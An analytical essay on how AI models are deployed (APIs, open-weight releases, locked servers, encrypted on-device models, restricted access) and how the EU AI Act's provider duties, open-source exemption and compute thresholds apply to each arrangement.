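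The case against treating fine-tuning as a deployment mode is that it modifies a model, and people can also modify a downloaded copy, whether the download was gated or public. If fine-tuning defined a mode, an open-weight release would belong to two modes at once. Lee and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a supply-chain stage separate from deployment, and point out that the company that fine-tunes a model need not be the one that first trained it. European Union rules also look at the modification, using the computing power it took as a test of whether the modifier takes on a developer's duties.

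Tinker is hard to classify if fine-tuning counts as a deployment mode. A customer who trains an add-on there and uses it through Tinker's API has much the same arrangement as a customer of OpenAI. If she exports the add-on and combines it with a public base model, she holds the adapted weights and the host can no longer withdraw them. The training is the same in both cases, but they differ in who holds a usable copy afterwards, which is already one of the criteria for telling modes apart.

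Fine-tuning is therefore better classed as an operation that a deployment mode may permit. "Fine-tuning service" is still a useful name for API access in which the host keeps the weights and lets customers train versions of the model. A description of such a service should state which fine-tuning methods it offers, what checks the host runs on the training data and the tuned model, and whether customers can export that model.

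## Arrangements that cross the categories

Tinker's customers can obtain an adapted model by exporting a file. Many other arrangements also change category partway through or combine features of several modes. The table below describes nine of them using the six criteria. The three that involve Alder are imaginary.

| Arrangement | Components handed over | Custody of the weights | Permitted operations | Eligibility | Licence terms | Continuing control | What decides the case |
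|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 through Mistral's API | None; outputs only | Mistral, and anyone who downloads the model | Sending prompts from a program | Mistral's customers | Z.AI's licence for Mistral; Mistral's terms for its customers | Mistral, not Z.AI | Custody |
| Mistral Large 4, 6–28 October 2026 | None; outputs only | Mistral | Sending prompts from a program | API customers | API terms; no licence for the weights yet | Mistral | Custody |
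| Mistral Large 4, from 29 October 2026 | Weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Running, modifying, fine-tuning and copying | Anyone | Permissive, except for companies that sell model hosting | No hold on existing copies | Custody |
| Heron on a locked server in a bank, with a key that Alder renews daily | Encrypted weights | Alder | Sending prompts | One bank | Negotiated contract | Alder can withdraw the model but may not be able to monitor it | Custody, although the bank has the machine |
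| The same server with a permanent key and no outside connection | Encrypted weights | Alder | Sending prompts | One bank | Negotiated contract | None | Custody and continuing control give different answers |
| Encrypted Heron in a phone app | Encrypted weights | Alder, unless users can extract the weights | Using the app's features | The app's users | The app's terms | Alder, through updates that reach the phone | Custody, which depends on how strong the protection is |
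| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | None; outputs only | Developer | Sending prompts, under different safeguards | May differ between the two names | Terms of service | Developer | Permitted operations |
| Restricted access for security users | None; outputs only | Developer | Sending prompts, often under different safeguards | Selected users | Often special terms | Developer | Eligibility |
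| Use only inside the developer | None leave the company | Developer | Whatever the staff's tools allow | Staff | Internal rules | Developer | Eligibility |

### When the host did not build the model

Mistral sells access to other companies' models as well as its own. According to Mistral's *Changelog*, it made Z.AI's open-weight model GLM 5.3 generally available on its API on 28 September 2026. The next day it announced that it would retire the previous version, GLM 5.2, on 31 October, which gave customers about a month to switch. A hospital running its own copy of GLM 5.3 could keep using it even if Mistral retired that version from its API.

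"Open-weight" correctly describes how Z.AI released GLM 5.3, and "API access" correctly describes what Mistral's customers get. "Continuing control" usually refers to the developer's control, but here Mistral can monitor, change or withdraw the service, while Z.AI can do none of this to Mistral's copy. It is therefore clearest to state who has control.

The idea of custody also applies when a customer rents the machine. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish self-hosting, which includes renting cloud machines, from managed hosting, in which another organisation takes responsibility for the infrastructure. A hospital that loads Heron onto a rented machine has custody, since it can move its copy to another cloud company. If it buys managed hosting instead, the host has custody, even if the host reserves a set of machines for that hospital.

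A gateway may also sit between the customer and the host, taking requests from customers and passing them to companies that run the models. OpenRouter is one example, and *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists it among the places that offer Mistral's newest large model. A gateway can refuse a customer even if it holds no weights, so the customer may depend on three companies for one reply.

Developers can regain some influence over hosts through the licence. Mistral Large 4 has a modified MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. Cornelißen explains that people may use, change and share the model commercially, but a company that sells "model as a service" needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, put a similar clause in the licence for its Kimi K3 model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights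 under custom licence*, that clause applies only to businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates.

Both licences define the service by whether outsiders get meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Both exempt gateways that merely relay requests, and products that use the model only within specific features. A travel agency could therefore run Mistral Large 4 behind a booking form without a separate licence. It is less clear whether the agency would need one for a chatbot that answered whatever a traveller typed, because, as Cornelißen points out, Mistral's licence doesn't define "meaningful control". The clause gives Mistral a legal claim against a host that ignores it, but doesn't let Mistral see the host's traffic.

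### Mistral Large 4 before and after its release

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026. Users could reach it only through an API. The announcement used the word "open-weight" six times. That day's changelog entry also called the model "open-weight" but said the open weights were coming soon. Three days later, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

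The weights Mistral put on Hugging Face on 29 October differ from those behind the original preview. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that Mistral had spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral's release post marked the preview's score as self-reported, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Because the weights changed, a safety test of the API in mid-October was a test of a different model from the one people can now download.

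Until 29 October, Mistral Large 4 met all six criteria for API access. The promise to release its weights did not change this, and people who planned around that promise were taking a risk. According to Le Recul, Mistral released its previous large model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. A European cloud company that expected the same terms would have learned on release day that it needed Mistral's permission to sell the new model as a service.

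The same risk arose with Kimi K3 as with Mistral's model. Moonshot offered K3 through its API in July 2026 and promised to release the weights under an open-source licence, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, but under a custom licence that places conditions on large companies. A label such as "API access, with weights announced" would have described either model accurately until its developer published the weights.

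Offering the API first is safer in one respect, because a developer can watch how people use a model before releasing the weights, which can't be undone. According to Cornelißen, Mistral acknowledged that observations since the preview suggested the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. It released the weights anyway and plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. People who run their own copies will benefit only if they install a newer version.

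### When the customer has the machine but not the model

Protected hardware can satisfy both organisations that can't send their data to an outside host and developers that won't give customers their model weights. For example, if a bank wants to use Heron inside its own building, Alder could send it a locked server that stores the weights in encrypted form.

When the server starts, its processor produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. A computer at Alder checks this record, a step called *remote attestation*, and sends the decryption key only if the software is a version that Alder has approved. The processor then decrypts the weights in a part of its memory that the bank's administrators can't read. The bank sends prompts and receives replies over its internal network, and none of its data leaves the building.

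The bank can touch and even unplug the server, but it can't copy Heron onto another machine, so it has physical possession of the server without custody of Heron. How much control Alder keeps depends on the key, as the next table shows.

| Installation | Who has the machine | Who has custody | What Alder can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's own data centre | Alder | Alder | Monitor, change and withdraw |
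| Locked server, key renewed daily | Bank | Alder | Withdraw; monitor or change only if the connection and contract allow it |
| Locked server, permanent key, no outside connection | Bank | Alder | Nothing without the bank's help |
| Ordinary server with unencrypted weights | Bank | Bank | Enforce the contract |

If the key expires every day, Alder can stop Heron by refusing to send the next one, even without seeing any prompts. Alder gives up visibility but keeps the power to withdraw. NTIA treated the loss of control and the loss of visibility as one event, which is right for a published model but not here. "Continuing control" should therefore be split into monitoring, changing and withdrawing.

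The permanent key creates a harder case. With no outside connection, Alder can't switch Heron off or correct a flaw, just as it couldn't with a downloaded copy. But the bank can't give Heron to anyone else without handing over the whole server, so one misused installation can't turn into thousands.

This case also shows a weakness in the definition of custody, which combines holding a usable copy with deciding where it runs. The bank holds a copy that it can use in only one box, so it meets half of the definition. A better test is whether someone can run the weights on a machine they choose. A hospital with a downloaded copy of Heron passes this test, but the bank doesn't.

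All of this assumes the protection works. Someone who has the server on a workbench for months has more chances to find a flaw than someone who can reach it only over the internet. An attacker who extracts the weights has custody of them, and the original contract with the bank is then no longer a good guide to who can run Heron. The locked server therefore suits a model whose theft would be harmful but tolerable better than one whose theft would be a disaster.

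### Encrypted weights on a phone

Alder could also store each of Heron's 8 billion weights in four bits, reducing the file to about 4 gigabytes, and include the model in a note-taking app. Models of this size are practical on personal devices. Solaiman and colleagues, for example, mention an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 that can run on a personal computer.

Encrypting a model's weights protects them while they are stored on a phone, but the phone has to decrypt them to run the model. If the app puts the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, a skilled owner of the phone may be able to copy them. Copying is much harder if a protected part of the processor decrypts the weights and runs the model. "Encrypted on the device" can describe either design, so it doesn't establish who has custody of the weights.

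Putting the weights on phones is riskier than putting them on the bank's server because far more people receive a copy. Alder knows the bank and can sue it. If 10 million people install the app, only one of them has to extract and post the weights to make a usable copy available to anyone. Heron would then have public weights without an open-weight release, as LLaMA did after its leak. An assessor who knows that ordinary tools can extract the weights should treat custody as already lost, even if nobody has posted a copy yet.

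Alder keeps some control because it can replace the weights when it updates the app, but a phone that stays offline will keep running the old ones. Solaiman and colleagues also note that powerful models on personal devices are hard to monitor. Users can usually do only what the app's interface allows, so their access is the same as hosted access except that the model runs on their own device. "On-device access" would be a sensible name, provided that the description also covers how the device protects the weights.

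### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Customers of both products send prompts and receive outputs but don't get the weights. Any scale that ranks deployments by level of access would put the two products at the same level.

A difference in the safeguards applied to two customers belongs under permitted operations, which cover what a user can technically do. If a filter blocks one customer's request for help with a software exploit but allows another's, the second customer can do something the first can't. Kembery and colleagues' access styles are too broad to record this difference, because both customers are sampling outputs. The permitted operations criterion can record it if the criterion also covers safeguards on outputs.

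Names do not reliably show whether two products use the same model or how a model is deployed. "GPT" covers many models with different deployment arrangements, whereas Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two products that offer the same model under different arrangements. A test of the model's knowledge might well apply to both products, but a test of how often Fable 5.1 refuses dangerous requests would not be evidence about Mythos 5.1.

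With restricted access, the host also chooses who may use the model. Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected security users, and OpenAI has a restricted arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. People who defend computer systems need help with tasks that look much like an attack, so a host may want to loosen its filters only for defenders it considers eligible. A description should specify whether the host reserves the whole model for selected users or sells the model widely and reserves some functions for them, because "restricted" can mean either.

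A developer that publishes weights may still restrict access to some versions of its models. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant of the model. It does not specify whether these partners hold the variant's weights or only use it remotely.

Internal use by the developer is the most restricted arrangement. Solaiman, Brammer, and Bengio and colleagues would each call such a model fully closed, since no outsider can use it. That label can mislead, because Alder's staff might use an unreleased Heron every day to write software that customers then install. "Internal use" is more accurate than "unreleased", and whether the law counts it as deployment is a separate question. If Alder gave accounts to 300 outside contractors, the arrangement would become restricted access, even if Alder announced nothing.

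### Available is not the same as accessible

Solaiman and colleagues call a component *available* if the developer has released it, and *accessible* if people have what they need to use it. They argue that people debating release focus too much on availability. They divide accessibility into resourcing, which covers hardware and money; technical usability, which includes interfaces, APIs and the skill a user needs; and utility, which includes the languages and kinds of input a model can handle.

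To show how these work, they compared two open-weight and two closed models that led a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025. The table gives some of their findings, with API prices per million input and output tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Private | Private |
| Chips needed to run one's own copy | 12 Nvidia H100s | 8 Nvidia H200s | Not possible | Not possible |
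| API price | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Who offers an API | Third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

For people who only wanted answers, whether a model's weights were public predicted little about its price or availability. The cheapest of the four models was open-weight, but Llama, the other open-weight model, cost more than Claude through an API. All four had chat interfaces. Only the two open-weight models could run on a customer's own hardware, and the chips needed to run Llama cost about $300,000 at its original precision, or $200,000 in a compressed form.

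The comparison has some weak points. Solaiman and colleagues enter "yes" for fine-tuning on all four models, although anyone with Llama's weights can train them by any method, while customers of a closed model can use only the methods its host offers. Their hardware figures for DeepSeek v3 also conflict. They put the model at about 1.3 terabytes, but eight H200s with 141 gigabytes each hold only 1.128 terabytes. They do warn that these figures are rough estimates.

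Kimi K3 makes the gap between availability and accessibility much larger. Moonshot's own site, Kimi, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight to convert bits into bytes:

2.8 trillion × 8 ÷ 8 = 2.8 terabytes

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 terabytes

Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* gives the same 1.4 terabytes for the 4-bit version. TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) puts the file on Hugging Face at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The difference probably comes from scaling factors for the compressed numbers and from some parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision.

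Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes around 20% more memory than storing it, which gives the following minimums. The costs use their early 2025 price of $32,000 for an H200 and exclude servers, electricity and staff.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Weights | With 20% added | H200s needed to hold it | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 2.8 TB | 3.36 TB | 24 | $768,000 |
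| 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 1.68 TB | 12 | $384,000 |
| The published file | 1.56 TB | 1.87 TB | 14 | $448,000 |

These estimates could be too low for long documents, since a model needs extra working memory for everything it has read. Digital Trends reports that K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time. This doesn't reduce the memory in the table, because the model may need a different set of parameters for the next fragment of text, so all of them have to be accessible. Someone could keep part of the model on a slower disk, but each reply would take longer.

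By the six criteria, K3 is clearly an open-weight release, but a small hospital would have to use it through a host. Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Moonshot's licence is therefore easier to enforce than it would be for a small model, because the companies that can afford to host K3 for many customers are easy to find and have something to lose in court. The licence gives little protection against a government's hackers, who may have the hardware to run K3 and won't care about the terms.

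Solaiman and colleagues are right that availability alone is a poor guide to who benefits from a model or misuses it. But accessibility should not be part of the definition of a deployment mode. One company with enough chips can serve thousands of people who have none, and a model that few people can run this year may run on cheaper hardware next year. Accessibility could change in either way without any action by Alder, whose published weights would be no easier to recall. It is better to record accessibility separately, with a date.

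### Which criteria stay stable

Custody was clear in almost every case once it was defined as the ability to run the weights on a machine of one's own choosing. It does not depend on a model's size or price. The exception is the phone app, where custody depends on how well the device protects the file, which outsiders may not know. Continuing control also worked as a criterion once its definition specified who has it and separated the powers to monitor, change and withdraw.

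The concept of eligibility is stable, even though a host can change the list of eligible users overnight. The components criterion needs a small correction for encryption. A bank with an encrypted file has in some sense received the weights but cannot read them, so the entry should specify whether the recipient can use the component outside the protected machine.

Permitted operations depend much more on current products. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and Mistral changed the reasoning settings of Large 4 between the preview and the release. The criterion is still necessary because only it clearly separates Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, but any list of operations will soon be out of date. Licence terms have a similar problem. Moonshot's $20 million threshold is a commercial choice, and Mistral chose to have no threshold.

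Prices and hardware requirements change even faster. Cornelißen reports that Mistral's list price for Large 4 fell from $1.36 per million input tokens when the preview began to $0.70 after the release, about three weeks later. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Stanciuc reports that a compressed version runs on four. A definition that called a model "open" only if a typical company could afford to run it would need revising every few months.

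### When to reclassify a model

A new set of weights should always get a new entry, even if the product keeps its name. The Large 4 that people downloaded on 29 October needed its own entry because Mistral had trained it further. A change in custody of the same weights should always lead to reclassification, whether it happens through publication, a leak, or a customer's discovery of how to copy the model out of a locked server. Once custody has spread, it can rarely be taken back, so deleting a download page should not return a model to the closed category.

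A change in eligibility changes the arrangement when the developer starts or stops choosing who gets access. Alder would change the arrangement by opening a restricted API to anyone with a payment card, but not by going from 40 approved customers to 45. It should still update the number of customers.

A change to permitted operations should qualify if it lets users do something that earlier safety tests didn't cover. Examples include adding fine-tuning to an API, letting customers export a merged model, and removing a filter on cyberattack requests. A new button in the chat application usually wouldn't qualify. Applying this criterion takes some judgement, and developers have an incentive to call their own changes minor, so they should publish each change so that others can dispute their assessment.

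Losing the power to withdraw a model should also lead to reclassification, even if custody stays the same. When Alder replaces the bank's daily key with a permanent one, the server looks the same, but Alder can no longer stop Heron. A new licence changes what users may legally do, and perhaps which openness label the model deserves, but it does not turn a download into an API or the reverse.

A fall in chip prices shouldn't change a model's category, but it can be a reason to reassess its risks. If Kimi K3 could someday run on a $5,000 computer, it would still be the same open-weight release as in July 2026, but far more people could fine-tune away its refusals. Moonshot couldn't restrict the copies already in circulation, so a developer of a very large model should consider before publication who will be able to run it several years later.

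## European Union rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. How a developer delivers such a model helps determine whether the developer has placed it on the EU market, whether the developer can claim an exemption for open-source models, and whether someone who changes the model takes on a provider's duties.

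The Act leaves much of the detail open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these tests. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They date from 18 July 2025 and still seem to be current, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gave the 2025 thresholds in late August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mentions guidelines of 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error.

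The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A common estimate for language models is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate changes to the weights. Heron, with 8 billion parameters, would therefore pass 10²³ operations after about 2.1 trillion tokens. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much computing power its training took. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, which brings further duties.

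### Placing a model on the market

A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The Commission gives nine examples, which the table matches to the deployment modes they most resemble.

| Commission's example | Closest deployment mode |
|---|---|
| Software library or package | Open-weight release or gated download, if it contains the weights |
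| API | API access, with or without fine-tuning |
| Upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository | Open-weight release |
| Physical copy | Delivery of the weights to a particular customer |
| Cloud computing service | Hosted or API access, sometimes through a third-party host |
| Copy on a customer's own infrastructure | Delivery of the weights to a particular customer |
| Chatbot on a website | Hosted access |
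| Mobile app | Hosted or on-device access |
| Internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights | Internal use |

At this stage, Alder therefore has a provider's duties whether it keeps Heron's weights to itself or gives them away. If it uploads them to Hugging Face, Alder is still the provider, not Hugging Face.

A model is placed on the EU market only once, at its first release there. If customers in the EU could use the API preview of Mistral Large 4, Mistral placed the model on the market when the preview opened on 6 October 2026, not when it published the weights on 29 October. Mistral trained the model further between those dates, but the Commission treats everything a provider does after the main training run begins as part of one model's lifecycle. That makes sense for documentation, since a provider can update one file instead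 of starting another. But it could make it unclear which weights a safety test covered, so the file should list each version with its date.

A developer can also become a provider without having any customers in the EU. Suppose Alder is a Canadian company and licenses its model Heron to a Canadian travel agency, which then sells its chatbot in France. The Commission would treat Alder as Heron's provider. If Alder had clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU, the agency would become the provider instead, even though it had no part in training the model.

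The last example in the table covers models that no outsider can use. An insurer that trains a general-purpose model and uses it only to decide claims has placed it on the market, because its decisions affect people's rights. Alder has also placed Heron on the market if it runs an essential part of its customer service on an unreleased version. It's less clear whether it has done so if its programmers use that model to write software that customers later install. The Commission doesn't define "essential" and says that each case needs its own assessment.

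The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. However, a company planning to sell a very large model may have to notify the Commission long before release. It has two weeks to do so once it knows that training will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

### The exemption for open-source models

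Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts some open-source providers from some documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative in the EU. The table lists their remaining duties.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
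| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A provider qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. *Access* means anyone interested can get the model for free. The provider may verify users for safety or security, but it can't turn people away unfairly, for example because of their nationality. A download limited to approved academics would not meet this requirement.

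*Use* means that Alder doesn't charge for Heron or use its intellectual property rights to limit what people do with it. Alder may ask for credit and may require people who share adapted versions to use similar terms. *Modification* and *redistribution* must be free too. Unless Alder's licence requires similar terms, someone who adapts Heron may sell the result under a closed licence.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about restrictions on use. One paragraph allows only those that ensure credit and similar terms. A later one also allows safety restrictions, if they are proportionate to a significant risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. This is presumably an exception to the first rule. A ban on using Heron to design weapons would then be acceptable, but a ban on using its output to train a rival model would not, because that protects Alder's business and not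 the public.

The provider also must not *monetise* the model, which the Commission interprets broadly. Alder would break this condition if it charged businesses but not academics, made users buy a support contract, or offered Heron only on its own website with advertisements. Collecting personal data from people who want the model also counts as monetisation, unless Alder uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. Alder could still publish Heron's weights and sell optional services, such as a premium version with extra features, as long as nobody had to buy anything to use the free version.

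Finally, the weights and the information on architecture and usage must all be public. Usage information covers at least what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The provider doesn't have to publish its training code, which the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires, so a model can qualify as open-source under the EU rules without meeting that definition.

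#### Why some duties stay

The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models can help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights and the other information already provides a high level of transparency. But publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two duties that deal with those questions still apply.

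The same two duties apply to closed models. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluated the training summary that Meta published for a closed model and scored it about 72 out of 100 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness.

The argument from transparency is weaker for the technical documentation, which would include how the provider tested the model and what the evaluations found. The programmer who downloads Heron can run her own tests, but she can't tell from the weights whether Alder ran any.

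Open models lose the exemption if they pose systemic risk. The Commission says only that an open licence isn't sufficient reason to exempt them, probably because openness may replace some of the paperwork but doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and publication can't be undone. The rule doesn't favour closed models either. A provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but it can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. Alder's API filters might help it meet its duties, but they wouldn't remove them.

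#### Three licences

Meta's Muse Glimmer is probably exempt if its total training compute stays below 10²⁵ operations and Meta has published adequate usage information. According to Hugging Face (2026), Meta released the 30-billion-parameter model on 10 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, which grants all four rights. By the formula above, its training would pass the threshold only after about 56 trillion tokens. Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger model, but the Commission doesn't count the computing power used to train that model. The total does include any computing power Meta used to generate training data that it keeps private.

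Llama 4's licence disqualifies it from the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. The licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission lists an almost identical clause as an example of a disqualifying restriction. The clause disqualifies the model even though hardly any company is that large.

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, is a more recent and much larger case. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. TechCentral.ie linked the release to the exemption in Article 53 and described Meta's strategy as in line with the Act, but the licence appears to rule the exemption out. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than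 $20 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model through an API or a similar service. The Commission lists "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases" among the terms that disqualify a licence. If Meta charges for that agreement, it is probably also monetising the model.

The download may also be a problem, because Mixpeek, a software vendor, reports that it is gated on Hugging Face. Checking users' identities is acceptable, but using their details for marketing would not be. Even with a new licence and no gate, Muse Spark Open would lose the exemption if it posed systemic risk. Counting only the 42 billion parameters in use at a time, its training would reach 10²⁵ operations at about 40 trillion tokens, or sooner if Meta also used a lot of computing power to generate private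 training data.

The same reasoning excludes Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3, whose licences have similar clauses for hosting companies. K3's licence also has a branding requirement for very large commercial users, according to The Indian Express. That requirement alone might be acceptable as a way of giving credit.

#### Criticisms of the exemption

Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, objects that the Act grants exemptions for open-source AI without defining it precisely, which encourages companies to build "openish" systems. She mainly discusses Article 2(12), a separate exemption for AI systems, but the rule for models uses the same phrase, "free and open-source". The Commission's guidelines answer much of this objection for models by listing forbidden licence terms, which companies can compare with their own licences. The list excludes several of the best-known open-weight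 models. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still interpret the phrase differently.

Kazeeva also finds the Act's open-source exemptions very limited, and concludes that the Act discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. The first point is fair, because an exempt provider avoids only two sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, having to appoint a representative. It must still publish usage information that overlaps with one of those sets. A company like Meta would therefore gain little by dropping a licence term that stops cloud companies from selling its model without an agreement.

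Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, wants a stricter standard, under which a model would count as open-source only if its architecture, training code, weights and training data were all public under unrestricted licences. Very few models qualify, so an exemption on those terms would rarely apply. The Commission's approach is easier to defend as a trade, in which providers who publish some information are excused from reporting similar information privately, but it is a poor guide to whether a model should be called open source.

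### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission doesn't want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on a provider's duties. A spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that many European businesses adapt existing models instead of developing their own, and that a small change shouldn't bring an undue burden. A downstream modifier therefore becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

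Suppose Alder trains a larger Heron, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. A hospital downloads them and fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of patient notes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for the modifier | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

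The hospital uses about 1/50,000 of the threshold amount of compute. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of Heron's original total. With LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, the hospital would use even less compute than the formula suggests.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of extra data takes more operations for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, modifiers of large models would become providers after training on much less data than modifiers of small models.

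If the hospital can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original training took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Heron's original training stayed below 10²⁵, so unless the Commission had designated it as posing systemic risk, the hospital's threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²². That is still almost 800 times what the hospital used, but the threshold would be 63 times higher if it knew the real figure. If Alder published that figure, its larger customers could use the higher threshold.

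The hospital might instead use Alder's fine-tuning service. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission says that who counts as the modifier may then depend on who controls the weights. Alder controls them, so it may well be responsible for the adapted version too, even though the hospital chose the training data. The footnote is the only place in the guidelines where the Commission explicitly treats control of the weights as important.

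A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

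#### What the compute test misses

Someone could train away Heron's refusals with far less computing power than the hospital used and remain thousands of times below the threshold, which is an obvious weakness of the test. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, since a third is only an indicative criterion and the underlying question is whether the change was significant. But under its less flexible FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third. A company that relied on the FAQ would have reason to complain if the Commission later held it responsible for a smaller change.

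The guidelines imply that the original provider should deal with modifications below the threshold. Part of the justification for the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will affect systemic risk. By the same logic, a developer that publishes a very capable model should expect people to remove its refusals and plan for that before release. It is sensible to put this duty on a company the Commission can find, but the person who removes the safeguards then has no duties as a provider.

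Computing power is also a rough measure of what a model can do. A start-up that distils a strong model may get a capable one cheaply, and the computing power used to train the strong model doesn't count towards the new model's total. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy", but defends it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission considered the burden on smaller companies, and says it may later use other measures, such as benchmark scores. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission also raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10²² in its draft to 10²³, so that fewer models would qualify.

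Companies make these estimates themselves. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their compute use and evaluation results. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but for a closed model they may know neither number in the formula.

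### Enforcement since August 2026

Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) confirms that enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

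The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million.

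The effect of these powers depends on how a model is delivered. Alder could obey an order to withdraw Heron from the EU by blocking European customers from its API, but the order would have little effect on weights already in circulation. A fine would still hurt Alder, so the threat of one may influence what it publishes next.

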